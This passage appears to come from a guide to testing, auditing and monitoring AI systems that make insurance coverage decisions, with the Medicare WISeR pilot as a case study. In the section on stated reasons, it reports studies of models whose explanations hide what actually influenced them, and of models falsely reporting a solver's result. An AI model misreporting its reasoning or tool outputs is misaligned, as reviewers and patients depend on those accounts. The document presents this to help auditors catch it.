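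Comparisons with human raters can also unfairly favor the model. Studies often measure how well a model agrees with the median of several raters, but measure human performance by how well individual raters agree with each other. The median is a steadier target than any single rater's score, so the model looks better than it should. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) instead compared each rater with the median of the others. On three software tasks, the best graders from earlier studies then fell below the human level overall, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

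### What an average conceals

Even with reliable reference verdicts, the percentage of correct answers is not a sufficient measure, as the invented figures below show.

| Type of case | Cases | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 0.5% | 49 |
| Turns on an exception | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.1% | 109 |

The model is right 98.9% of the time, but it is wrong for nearly a third of the people who depend on an exception. Their cases are 2% of the total and account for more than half of the errors. An update could raise overall accuracy while making results worse for them. If it cut the error rate to 0.2% on ordinary cases and raised it to 35% on exception cases, overall accuracy would rise to 99.1%.

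A random audit may not reveal the problem. Only 60 of the 10,000 cases (0.6%) are exception errors, so an audit of 200 cases has about a 30% chance of including none (0.994^200). Even if the audit catches one, the auditors will typically see two or three errors of different kinds, with nothing to suggest that one group of cases has a 30% error rate.

*Stratified sampling* solves this by drawing separately from each type of case. If the auditors take 100 ordinary cases and 100 exception cases, they can expect about 30 errors among the exception cases. Even with only 20 exception cases, they would miss the problem less than once in a thousand audits. To estimate the overall error rate, they weight each group by its share of the caseload, here 98% and 2%. The figure for ordinary cases is less precise, however, because the audit now includes only 100 of them.

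Exception cases are hard to find because a model that overlooks an exception does not record that it applied. Under the injection rule, however, every wrongly refused patient like Maria is among the refusals that cite incomplete physiotherapy. Approvals that cite intolerance may include some based on assessments that were too old. Auditors can therefore group cases by verdict and clause cited, sample every group, and take extra cases from the groups where a missed exception would end up. They should also search the files directly for signs of emergency conditions, since those patients may be in any group.

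Small error rates per rule add up over a whole file, as with the rule lists in SafePyramid. If each of the 36 checks on an Erste Bank loan application is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 70% of files (0.99^36) have no errors and the other 30% have at least one. For 99% of files to have no errors, each check would have to be right 99.97% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, for instance when a bad scan spoils several checks at once, so the share of files with errors may be lower. An institution should therefore count the files with any error as well as the errors per check.

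### How many error-free cases are enough

How much a perfect score proves depends on the number of cases. Suppose the model's true error rate is p. It gets any one case right with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A conventional 95% bound rules out every value of p for which a perfect run would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

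p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Cases without an error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 43 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For all but very small tests, 3 divided by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes at least log 0.05 / log 0.999 cases, or just over 2,994, so the model must get 2,995 cases right. Lonkar derives the same number for financial documents. If the model makes one error, the test needs roughly 4,700 cases.

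The bound applies only to caseloads like the one sampled. In a random sample of 2,995 cases from the invented caseload above, about 60 would depend on an exception. If the model decided every case correctly, the institution could state that its overall error rate was below 0.1%, but the error rate for exception cases could still be as high as 4.9%. To show a rate below 0.1% for exception cases alone, the institution would need 2,995 of them and would have to search about 150,000 files to find them. Few institutions can do that, so most will have to accept and state a much looser bound for rare exceptions.

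The cases also have to be independent. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier's template are not separate trials, and the same is true of test patients who differ only in name. Repeating a case doesn't add independent cases either, since a model may give the same right answer every time, just as Opus 4.6 kept giving the same wrong answers in the spacecraft test.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the same bound for software that detects AI-written text, and adds that the auditors must fix the number of cases in advance. If they instead stop when the results look good, they need a different calculation. Once developers correct the system in response to failed cases, those cases no longer count as evidence of the error rate, and the institution needs new ones.

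Bounding the error rates of several rule types at once takes more cases. If an institution wants to be 95% confident that ten bounds all hold, the simplest method is to allow each a 0.5% chance of being wrong instead of 5%. Each rule type then needs 5,296 error-free cases to show an error rate below 0.1%.

### Test cases for the injection rule

A random sample of files shows how often a system errs in practice, but it may not include rare combinations of facts. Testers can construct those cases themselves. The injection rule has only 16 combinations, so an insurer can test them all, but a rule with 20 conditions has over a million.

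Aviation software engineers use a shortcut called modified condition/decision coverage. For each condition, the tester finds two cases that differ only in that condition and have different verdicts. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) calls these two cases an independence pair. Pairs can share cases, so three of the four combinations are enough for the rule "X and Y", according to *Efficient Test Data Generation for MC/DC with OCL and Search* (2024).

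Cases 1 to 5 in the table meet this standard for the injection rule. In the misread formula, the one-year limit also cancels the emergency override.

| Case | A: six weeks completed | B: cannot tolerate it | C: assessment over a year old | D: emergency | Correct verdict | Misread formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | True | False | False | Covered | Covered | Maria's case |
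| 2 | False | False | False | False | Not covered | Not covered | Differs from case 1 only in B |
| 3 | False | True | True | False | Not covered | Not covered | Differs from case 1 only in C |
| 4 | True | False | False | False | Covered | Covered | Differs from case 2 only in A |
| 5 | False | False | False | True | Covered | Covered | Differs from case 2 only in D |
| 6 | False | False | True | True | Covered | **Not covered** | Emergency with an old assessment |
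| 7 | True | False | True | False | Covered | Covered | Completed physiotherapy with an old assessment |

The first five cases catch many errors. A system that omits the exception fails case 1, and one that omits the time limit fails case 3. The misread formula still passes all five because the only emergency patient among them has a recent assessment, but it fails case 6.

*Fault Based Techniques for Testing Boolean Expressions* (Badhera, Purohit and Taruna, 2012) classifies such wrong groupings as associative shift faults. Whether the shortcut catches this fault depends on which pairs the tester picks. An emergency patient who matched case 3 in everything else would also have formed a valid pair, and because her assessment is old, that pair would have exposed the error.

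Case 7 detects a different wrong grouping, in which the limit applies to completed physiotherapy as well as intolerance, but not to emergencies. A formula with that fault passes the other six cases. So besides the independence pairs, testers should check that each exception and time limit affects only the routes to coverage it is supposed to affect.

Each threshold needs two test cases, one that just meets it and one that just misses it. For a request on 1 September 2026, an assessment from 1 September 2025 is exactly a year old and still counts, while one from 31 August 2025 does not. A patient with 42 days of physiotherapy has completed six weeks, and one with 41 has not. A test that used only round figures well above and below the limit would have missed GPT-5.4's March error on a building project worth exactly £500 million.

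Testers can also change facts that should make no difference, such as the patient's name, the order of the documents or the wording of the referral letter. If the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. The test needs no reference verdict, so an insurer can cheaply run thousands of comparisons on real files. It cannot detect an error that the model makes every time, and the testers have to be sure that the fact is irrelevant. A patient's age, for example, might matter to the emergency list.

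Unlike a logic engine, a language model may judge one file correctly and misjudge another that states the same four facts in different words, so each combination of facts needs several files. Some should contain misleading details, such as an emergency condition that the patient's mother has, and others should lack a decisive date, so that the correct verdict is "undetermined".

### Weighing errors by severity

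Errors of the same type can do very different amounts of harm. Clegg and colleagues give the example of bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave the lungs permanently sensitive to high levels of oxygen. Omitting an old course of treatment from a patient's summary is usually harmless. But patients routinely receive extra oxygen under general anaesthetic, so omitting bleomycin could kill a patient who is about to have one.

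Lonkar proposes assigning each type of fact to one of five classes, from cosmetic to critical for safety or the law, before anyone sees the test results. The class depends on how the fact will be used. A wrong date is a nuisance in a search index but critical if it determines a filing deadline.

An institution can then give each error a weight and add up the total, but a weighted total can hide a serious error just as an average can. Suppose an insurer gives a wrongful approval a weight of 1 and refusing an emergency patient a weight of 50. A system with 100 wrongful approvals scores 100, while one with nine wrongful approvals and one refused emergency patient scores 59 and looks better. Lonkar proves that any weighted average has this weakness and recommends separate limits for critical errors that a system must meet whatever its total. Each limit should apply to the upper bound of the error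 rate, so that a system does not pass just because a small test found no errors.

For the injection rule, the insurer might set one limit for refused emergency patients, a looser one for other wrongful denials and a third for wrongful approvals. It can use the weighted total to choose between systems that meet all three limits.

### How often people get it wrong

These limits are easier to set if the institution knows how often its human reviewers err. The best-known figures on coverage decisions come from *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). Investigators examined 430 denials from one week in June 2019 by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. They estimated that 13% of refusals to authorise care concerned requests that met Medicare's coverage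 rules, and that 18% of refusals to pay for care already received concerned claims that met both Medicare's coverage rules and the insurer's billing rules.

These are error rates among denials only. Medicare Advantage insurers refused about 5% of authorisation requests in 2018. If that rate also held in 2019, they wrongly refused about 0.65% of all requests. A model that wrongly refused 1% of all requests could therefore be 99% accurate and still make more wrongful refusals than the process it replaced.

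Many of the denials in the 13% came from stricter criteria that the insurer had applied, not from a misreading, and the investigators could not always tell whether CMS allowed this. For example, one insurer refused a back scan for a 91-year-old because she had not completed six weeks of treatment, which Medicare's rule does not require. In two other cases, the insurer plainly misapplied the coverage rules for spinal injections. In one of them, it wrongly claimed that the rule excluded injections at the top of the neck.

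Most of the wrongful payment refusals came from reviewers who overlooked a document or from badly programmed software. One programming error may have affected 163 further claims.

The method for setting reference verdicts probably made the 13% figure slightly too low. Specialists in medical billing checked every case, and a physician reviewed those that needed medical judgement. A panel of three physicians then discussed the case if the first physician considered the care necessary or wanted a second opinion. If the first physician wrongly sided with the insurer and had no doubts, nobody corrected the mistake.

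Appeals corrected only some of these errors. Within three months, the insurers had reversed 3% of their authorisation denials as wrong, although 13% of the denied requests met the rules. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026, reports that 19 insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 95% of the refusals that were appealed.

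Insurers reversed about 17% of all their refusals, and nobody knows how many of the 82% that went unchallenged were also wrong. The 95% reversal rate on appeal is not an error rate for all refusals, because people probably appeal when they have a strong case, and an appeal can include new evidence. Refusal rates ranged from 0.4% to 23% across insurers, which is hard to explain by differences between patients alone.

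An insurer's own audit may not measure these errors either. Parduhn (2026) reports in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that UnitedHealth reviewed how its insurance arm develops medical policies and found minor problems, but did not examine how staff and software apply those policies. The inspector general's samples contain only denials, so they cannot be used to estimate the rate of wrongful approvals.

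To compare a model fairly with its own reviewers, an institution has to test both on the same files, against the same reference verdicts, and report each type of case and each direction of error separately. In the Bonn study, the people being tested helped set the reference verdicts, which an institution should avoid. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably work more carefully than usual, so mixing the test files into their normal queue will give a more realistic figure.

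## Reviewing and monitoring decisions in use

A test before launch shows how often a system errs on the test files. Once it handles real requests, somebody still has to find the individual errors, correct them and notice when the error rate changes. Most institutions rely on human review for this. How well this works depends on which files reviewers open and what they have already seen when they form a view.

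### What each kind of review can catch

Suppose an insurer's model processes 1,000 requests. It denies 300, 60 of them wrongly, and approves 700, 35 of them wrongly. A clinician reviews every denial before the letter goes out and catches 40 of the 60 wrongful ones. That leaves 20 wrongful denials and all 35 wrongful approvals, because nobody reviews the approvals. If patients appeal one in ten of the remaining wrongful denials, the insurer learns of two more errors. It then knows about 42 of the 95 errors, and nothing in its records distinguishes the other 53 from correct decisions.

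The clinician in this example notices two thirds of the errors in the files she reads. The table applies the same rate to other ways of choosing files. It assumes that the model flags 100 requests as uncertain and that these include 10 of the errors.

| Files a person reads | Number of files | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 1,000 | About 63 | About 32 |
| Denials only | 300 | 40 | 55 |
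| Cases the model flags | 100 | About 7 | About 88 |
| A random sample | 100 | About 6 | About 89 |

Reading every case might be best if the clinician could keep up her detection rate, but she probably couldn't. At ten minutes a file, all 1,000 files would take about 167 hours, compared with 50 hours for the denials alone. More than 90% of the files need no correction, so she may well start skimming.

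A model can flag problems that it recognises, such as an illegible scan or a missing date, but it usually won't flag a case where it has misapplied a guideline without recognising the error. Software that flagged inconsistent answers would also have missed the errors that Claude Opus 4.6 kept repeating in the spacecraft test. An insurer can get better flags by, for example, running a logic engine alongside the model or searching the files of refused patients for phrases like "unable to continue".

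A random sample catches few errors, but it lets the insurer estimate the error rate for all 1,000 requests, including approvals. Flagged cases can't provide that estimate, because they differ from the rest.

In a blind second reading, the reviewer gets the file and the guideline but not the model's verdict. Software then compares the two answers, and a third person settles any disagreement. An insurer can use this method on any selection of files. It takes longer than checking a finished letter, but it is suited to catching errors like the one in Maria's case. Both facts in her refusal letter are correct, so a clinician who checks the letter against the file may well sign it. A blind reader has to work through the rule herself, so she is more likely to reach the exception for intolerance, provided she has the full rule. A quicker compromise is to have the reviewer record her own answers to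 the four conditions before she sees the verdict.

Review can also introduce errors. If the clinician wrongly overturned 5% of the 240 correct denials, she would add 12 wrongful approvals, and nobody would check those either.

### Do professionals notice wrong advice?

The two-thirds detection rate is invented, and real reviewers may do worse once they have seen the model's answer. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily *automation bias*.

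*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

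The average includes the three cases where the advice was sound, so if the planted errors affected only their own cases, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. The trial was small, and diagnosis is a different task from applying coverage rules. Half of the advice was wrong, far more than in any system an insurer would use. Doctors who see one error in fifty cases have less reason to be suspicious, so they might well miss a larger share of the errors.

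Specialists did better in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2025). 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate. Wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of 7%, and the AI improved the experts' performance overall. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make them more severe. The rate may be low partly because the experts gave their own estimates before they saw the advice, which is a reason to have insurance reviewers decide first too. The tasks differ too much to compare the result directly with the Pakistani trial.

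Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. In an older study with 27 radiologists, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the least experienced group classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when a suggestion presented as coming from an AI was right, and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%.

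An insurer can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing files with known wrong verdicts into their queue and withdrawing them before any letter goes out. Without such a test, if clinicians override only 1% of the model's denials, the insurer can't tell whether the model is excellent or the clinicians aren't reading the files. The test needs a fair number of planted files, because a team that catches 12 of 20 errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Some of the planted errors should be missed exceptions, because a reviewer who spots a wrong patient name may still overlook a missing clause.

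### Stated reasons and actual causes

Reviewers usually read the model's explanation along with its verdict, but it may leave out what actually determined the answer.

Anthropic researchers tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a note that a professor favours a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

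Rates are much lower without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) asked models pairs of questions like "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. Systematic contradictions of this kind appeared in 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This test detects only rationalisations that end in a contradiction, so it would miss many of the cases in the Anthropic study. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, and the rates for current models will differ.

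In a related failure, models wrote formal logic for confidentiality agreements and then reported that the solver had reached a definite verdict, when it had returned "neutral". An insurer therefore shouldn't treat the explanation as a record of how the model decided, but can still check whether the cited clause exists, whether the quotation is in the file, and whether these facts lead to this verdict under the whole rule. If the explanation passes all three checks, the verdict is justified, however the model arrived at it. Maria's refusal passes the first two checks but fails the third.

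The insurer can test whether a fact affected the verdict by changing that fact and running the case again. If the model approved coverage for Maria because of the physiotherapist's note, removing the note from a copy of her file should reverse the verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the note wasn't the reason, even if the explanation cites it.

### Paying contractors for denials: the WISeR pilot

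Medicare's WISeR pilot relies on clinicians to review denials and pays their employers for the denials that stand. Traditional Medicare rarely required advance approval before the pilot. Since 1 January 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have had to either request it for 13 services, including epidural steroid injections, or have their claims reviewed before payment. The pilot runs until the end of 2031. KFF, a health research organisation, estimates that it covers 207,500 patients in its first year, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

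According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, when a contractor refuses a request that doesn't meet Medicare's criteria, CMS pays it a share of the service's average cost in the region, after several adjustments. The contractor can earn only one payment per patient and service, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and it bears the cost of every resubmission. If the refusal is overturned on appeal, the contractor gets nothing or has to pay the money back. By contrast, CMS covers the review costs of the companies that normally process Medicare claims.

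CMS lists several safeguards besides the clinician's review of every denial. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss each resubmission with another clinician. CMS also audits the contractors' decisions and can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or expel a contractor from the pilot. It pays contractors less if they are slow or inaccurate. However, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the program, says a low quality score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%.

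The invented example shows why the size of that reduction matters. Suppose the contractor earns $100 for each denial that stands. The clinician leaves 260 denials, appeals reverse two, and the contractor receives $25,800 for the remaining 258. If she had caught all 60 wrongful denials, it would have received $24,000 for 240. A 5% penalty would reduce the $25,800 to $24,510, which is still more than $24,000, while a 10% penalty would reduce it to $23,220. Losing the payment on appeal has little effect because 18 of the 20 remaining wrongful denials never reach an appeal. Real contractors also risk the other sanctions, and their payments vary by service and region, so the example shows only that a contractor can earn more by leaving wrongful denials in place.

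### What the released records show

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot and published about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages on 27 October. EFF's list of their contents includes CMS's letters to four of the six contractors. The table summarises Hanson's description of the letters and the replies.

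| Contractor | CMS's complaint | Contractor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February: 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February: it had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients, and might lack adequate processes for complaints | Said it joined about a month late, that the problems were technical and did not affect clinical review, and that it met the deadlines as of 28 February |
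| Virtix Health, Washington | 17 March: some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions | No written reply in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February: its online portal had missed the original deadline of 5 January and an extension to 5 February | No written reply in the release |

CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payment. EFF describes Virtix as the contractor that had to submit such a plan, so CMS may have required one from both. Virtix later told a reporter that putting prior authorisation into practice had "presented challenges that have tested existing provider workflows" (Howie, 2026, *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program*). It did not answer follow-up questions about how it was handling those challenges or how much it earned from denials.

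The patient's doctor is best placed to spot a reviewer's error, but she can't do so if the denial letter omits the criterion the patient failed. Without it, she can't tell whether the reviewer missed an exception or only needs another document.

Status reports in the September release show that contractors often missed the 72-hour target. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Two of the contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. These figures don't measure how many denials were wrong. CMS chose the 13 services because it considers them prone to fraud and waste, so a high denial rate could mean that the reviews are working as intended. It could also reflect missing paperwork from doctors who had never needed prior approval for these services.

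The records also describe errors in the other direction. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software lacked features and was not fully tested. The company planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, and called this "the only path available" because CMS would not postpone the start. Any unjustified requests in that period would have been approved without review.

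Figures from Texas provide a little evidence about what the clinicians do. PYMNTS, citing reporting by *Washington Post Intelligence*, gives an approval rate of 62% at first submission, rising to 84% after physician review at the contractor, Cohere Health. If both figures describe the same requests, about 58% of those not approved immediately were approved later, which would be unlikely if the clinicians simply signed whatever the software proposed. However, the requesting doctors may have supplied missing documents after the first submission, and the figures don't show how many of the remaining denials were correct.

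In Washington State, some doctors doubt that a trained physician reviews the denials at all. The state medical association's policy director told Howie that, in their view, a trained physician would never make some of these decisions. EFF questions whether the reviewers have enough time and authority to override the software. According to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), CMS maintains that licensed clinicians determine all recommendations for non-payment and use transparent, evidence-based procedures. EFF and CMS could both be right, because a licensed clinician can make every decision and still rely too heavily on what the software shows.

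### What the records leave open

None of these accounts shows how many errors came from AI. A wrong denial could come from a model or a clinician misreading the file, a missing page or a wrongly entered code. Some problems were unrelated to judging requests. In Arizona, for example, doctors received approval but weren't paid, because Medicare requires a tracking number that often arrived days later. EFF had asked for tests of the software's accuracy, but when it published the September records, it still described the AI systems as largely unknown.

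The letters also don't establish whether patients lost necessary care. The evidence of delay is stronger. In April, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the pilot, published a survey of 16 Washington hospitals. According to Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, procedures that had taken about two weeks now took four to eight. At the University of Washington's hospitals, approvals took 15 to 20 days instead of one to three, and almost 100 patients were waiting for epidural injections. Hospitals that dislike the pilot supplied these figures, but CMS's own letters and status reports describe the same problem.

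The senator's report also describes the case of Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old with severe back pain. Virtix refused his request for an epidural injection on 4 March. His doctor appealed, and the approval came on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the original request. By then he had cancelled a cruise and had been unable to drive or leave the house. Edgerly eventually got his injection, so a count of patients who permanently lost care would leave him out. The report doesn't say why Virtix refused the request or what changed on appeal, so we can't tell from his case whether anyone misapplied the criteria.

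To answer these questions, CMS would need to draw a random sample of approvals and denials, have independent experts decide each case without knowing whether it was approved or denied, and trace every error to the step that caused it. It would also need the software's original recommendation, to see whether the clinician changed it. CMS says it audits contractors regularly, but an overall accuracy score would not separate the software's errors from the clinician's.

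### GAO and Congress

On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before launching it. GAO rejected the health department's argument that the notice announcing the pilot was only guidance. Because the companies that process Medicare claims must follow the contractors' findings when they pay or refuse claims, GAO found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the contractors. It added that the new technology and the payment scheme could affect which claims Medicare approves, even though the coverage criteria stay the same. GAO did not find that any denials had been wrong, and it called the pilot's ultimate effect on coverage decisions unclear.

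The finding let opponents use a faster procedure to seek repeal. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. In July the Senate refused, by 46 votes to 50, to take up a resolution to repeal the pilot. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that senators voted along party lines. The House bill then stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that leaves the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents can try again in the next spending bill.

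In April, CMS postponed two services planned for the pilot "to allow additional time for operational readiness", according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. A planning document from June 2025 lists more urgent services that might be added later, including cancer treatment and air ambulances. A three-week delay could do far more damage with those services than with a routine injection.

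### Keeping the system fixed and testing it again

Scores can change without an announcement, as Opus 4.6's did, so an insurer should use a dated version of the model wherever the supplier offers one. The insurer should record the model version, prompt, settings and guideline edition with every verdict.

Even then, it is worth rerunning a fixed set of test cases every week, such as those already written for the injection rule. The insurer should run each case several times before launch to learn how much the answers vary by chance. If a verdict that never varied in those runs changes, staff can stop automatic decisions and handle requests themselves while someone investigates. Stopping them requires a named person with the authority to switch the system off.

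Suppliers retire old model versions, so the insurer will eventually have to switch. Before switching, it can run the new version alongside the old one on live requests without using the new version's answers. If the two disagree on 30 of 1,000 requests, experts need to read only those 30 to see which errors the new version fixes and which it adds. This comparison can't reveal errors that both versions make, so the new version also has to pass the full test.

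A change to the guideline requires the same care, and experts also have to revise the reference verdicts before anyone repeats the test. If the insurer shortens the physiotherapy requirement from six weeks to four, for example, a patient who has completed five weeks changes from "not covered" to "covered". Her old reference verdict is then wrong, and a model that follows the new rule would appear to fail.

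Between tests, staff can watch how often the system cites each clause. If refusals for incomplete physiotherapy rise from 12% to 18% of requests in the week after an update, staff should read a sample of those refusals. A stable rate is only weak evidence that the decisions are correct, since the model may have missed the same exception all along.

### Why reversal rates on appeal mislead

Appeals are the most visible evidence of wrong denials, and institutions often measure quality by the share of appeals that succeed. In the invented example, 260 denials remain after the clinician's review, and 20 of them, about 8%, are wrong. Two of the wrongly denied patients appeal and win. If six of the correctly denied patients also appeal and lose, the reversal rate is two out of eight, or 25%, about three times the actual share of wrong denials.

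Now suppose the insurer improves its letters so that they name the clause and the exceptions to it, and ten of the 20 wrongly denied patients appeal. The reversal rate rises to ten out of 16, or 63%. The system decides as before and more patients get the care they are due, but its performance appears to have become much worse. An insurer could also improve the figure by writing vaguer letters.

The high reversal rates in Medicare Advantage, such as the 95% for nursing facilities, have the same problem. According to Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI*, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of prior authorisation refusals in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed only about 10% of refusals on appeal. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, argues that the process is especially hard on older patients and notes that some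 medical material is written for readers with a year of university education.

Each successful appeal shows one way the system can fail, and the insurer can then look for the same failure in the cases of patients who didn't appeal.

### Auditing approvals

Hardly anyone complains about wrongful approvals, so the insurer has to look for them itself by drawing approved files at random and having someone read them blind. In the example, 5% of approvals are wrong. A sample of 60 approved files would therefore contain three errors on average, though the auditors might not notice them all, and the chance that it contains none is less than 5%. The insurer should also add files from approvals that rest on an exception.

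Monitoring matters more when an institution reduces its checks. According to PYMNTS, CMS planned to let WISeR doctors skip the request for approval from July 2026 if at least 90% of their services had been authorised. This spares reliable doctors much work. But if a contractor's system wrongly approves a certain kind of request, doctors who submit many such requests will qualify more easily, and fewer people will see their files afterwards. Regularly reviewing a sample of exempt doctors' files would catch these errors.

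### Reopening past cases

When an appeal or audit reveals an error, correcting that one file is rarely enough, because a model or logic engine that misreads a clause has probably done so in other cases too. Medicare's safeguards for WISeR mostly depend on the affected doctor or patient to resubmit or appeal, so they don't help people who accept a wrong refusal.

Suppose an insurer learns on 1 September that its model has not applied the exception for intolerance since an update on 1 May. In those four months it denied 1,200 requests, 480 of them for incomplete physiotherapy. To find the patients who qualified for the exception, the insurer has to go back to the original documents. Searching the stored records for patients whose answer to "cannot tolerate physiotherapy" was "met" is not enough, because if the model missed the physiotherapist's note, it will have stored "not met" or "not shown",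 and the search will miss those patients.

A word search might pick out 100 of the 480 files for immediate attention. If the insurer then read a random 100 of the other 380 and found no errors, the error rate among those 380 could still be as high as 3%, or about 11 patients. Reading all 480 files would remove that doubt and take one clinician two weeks (80 hours at ten minutes a file). The clinician should start with patients who may have an emergency condition and those still waiting for treatment.

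The insurer should then contact the patients it wrongly refused, explain the error and approve the injection without making them apply again. If a patient paid for the treatment herself, the insurer should reimburse her. If she no longer needs the injection or has become too ill for it, the insurer should record the harm, because counting only the corrected decisions would make the error look fully repaired.

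Correcting wrongful approvals requires more caution. The insurer can't undo an injection, and it may end up demanding repayment from a patient or doctor who relied on the approval in good faith. Robodebt shows the harm that can result when an agency bases such demands on another automated calculation. If the insurer has a legal right to recover the money, a person should confirm the error in each file before the insurer demands repayment.

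Finally, the insurer has to establish when the error began. If the earlier version of the system is still available, the insurer can run some of the affected files through it and see whether the verdicts change. If the old version makes the same mistake, the update didn't cause it, and the insurer has to check decisions made before 1 May as well. An insurer that didn't store the model version, prompt and guideline edition with each verdict may have to reopen every relevant refusal since the launch.

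## Arguing that the system is safe enough

By now the insurer has test results, audit samples, a monitoring plan and a list of rules that has been checked. Someone still has to decide whether these together justify using the system. An *assurance case* sets out the argument for that decision so that people who did not build the system can challenge it.

### Where assurance cases come from

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Regulators had found that detailed technical rules lag behind the technology. They now set a goal, and the operator has to show that its system meets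 that goal.

Under British defence standards, a safety case must show that the risks are acceptable for one particular use in one particular setting. A safety case for injection requests therefore doesn't cover mortgages, or even another insurer's injection requests. "Assurance case" is the broader term, because the same method works for security and other properties.

The basic part is a *claim*, a statement that is either true or false. *Evidence* is something people can inspect, such as test results or an expert's signed comparison of the stored rule with the policy. The *argument* is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. People sometimes leave out the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework that attaches evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in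 between.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish what a test measured from what the institution wants to know. For example, a test might show that the system handled 1,500 urgent requests without a wrongful denial, but the institution wants to know whether it will wrongly refuse fewer than 2 in 1,000 next year. The test result supports that claim only under certain assumptions, such as that next year's files will resemble the test files. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the same evidence could have appeared if the claim were false. A low override rate fails this check, because careless reviewers would also produce one.

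A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt it. An audit that finds a refused emergency patient rebuts the claim that no emergency patient is refused. If the developers saw the test files while writing the prompt, this undercuts a good test score, although the system may still be accurate.

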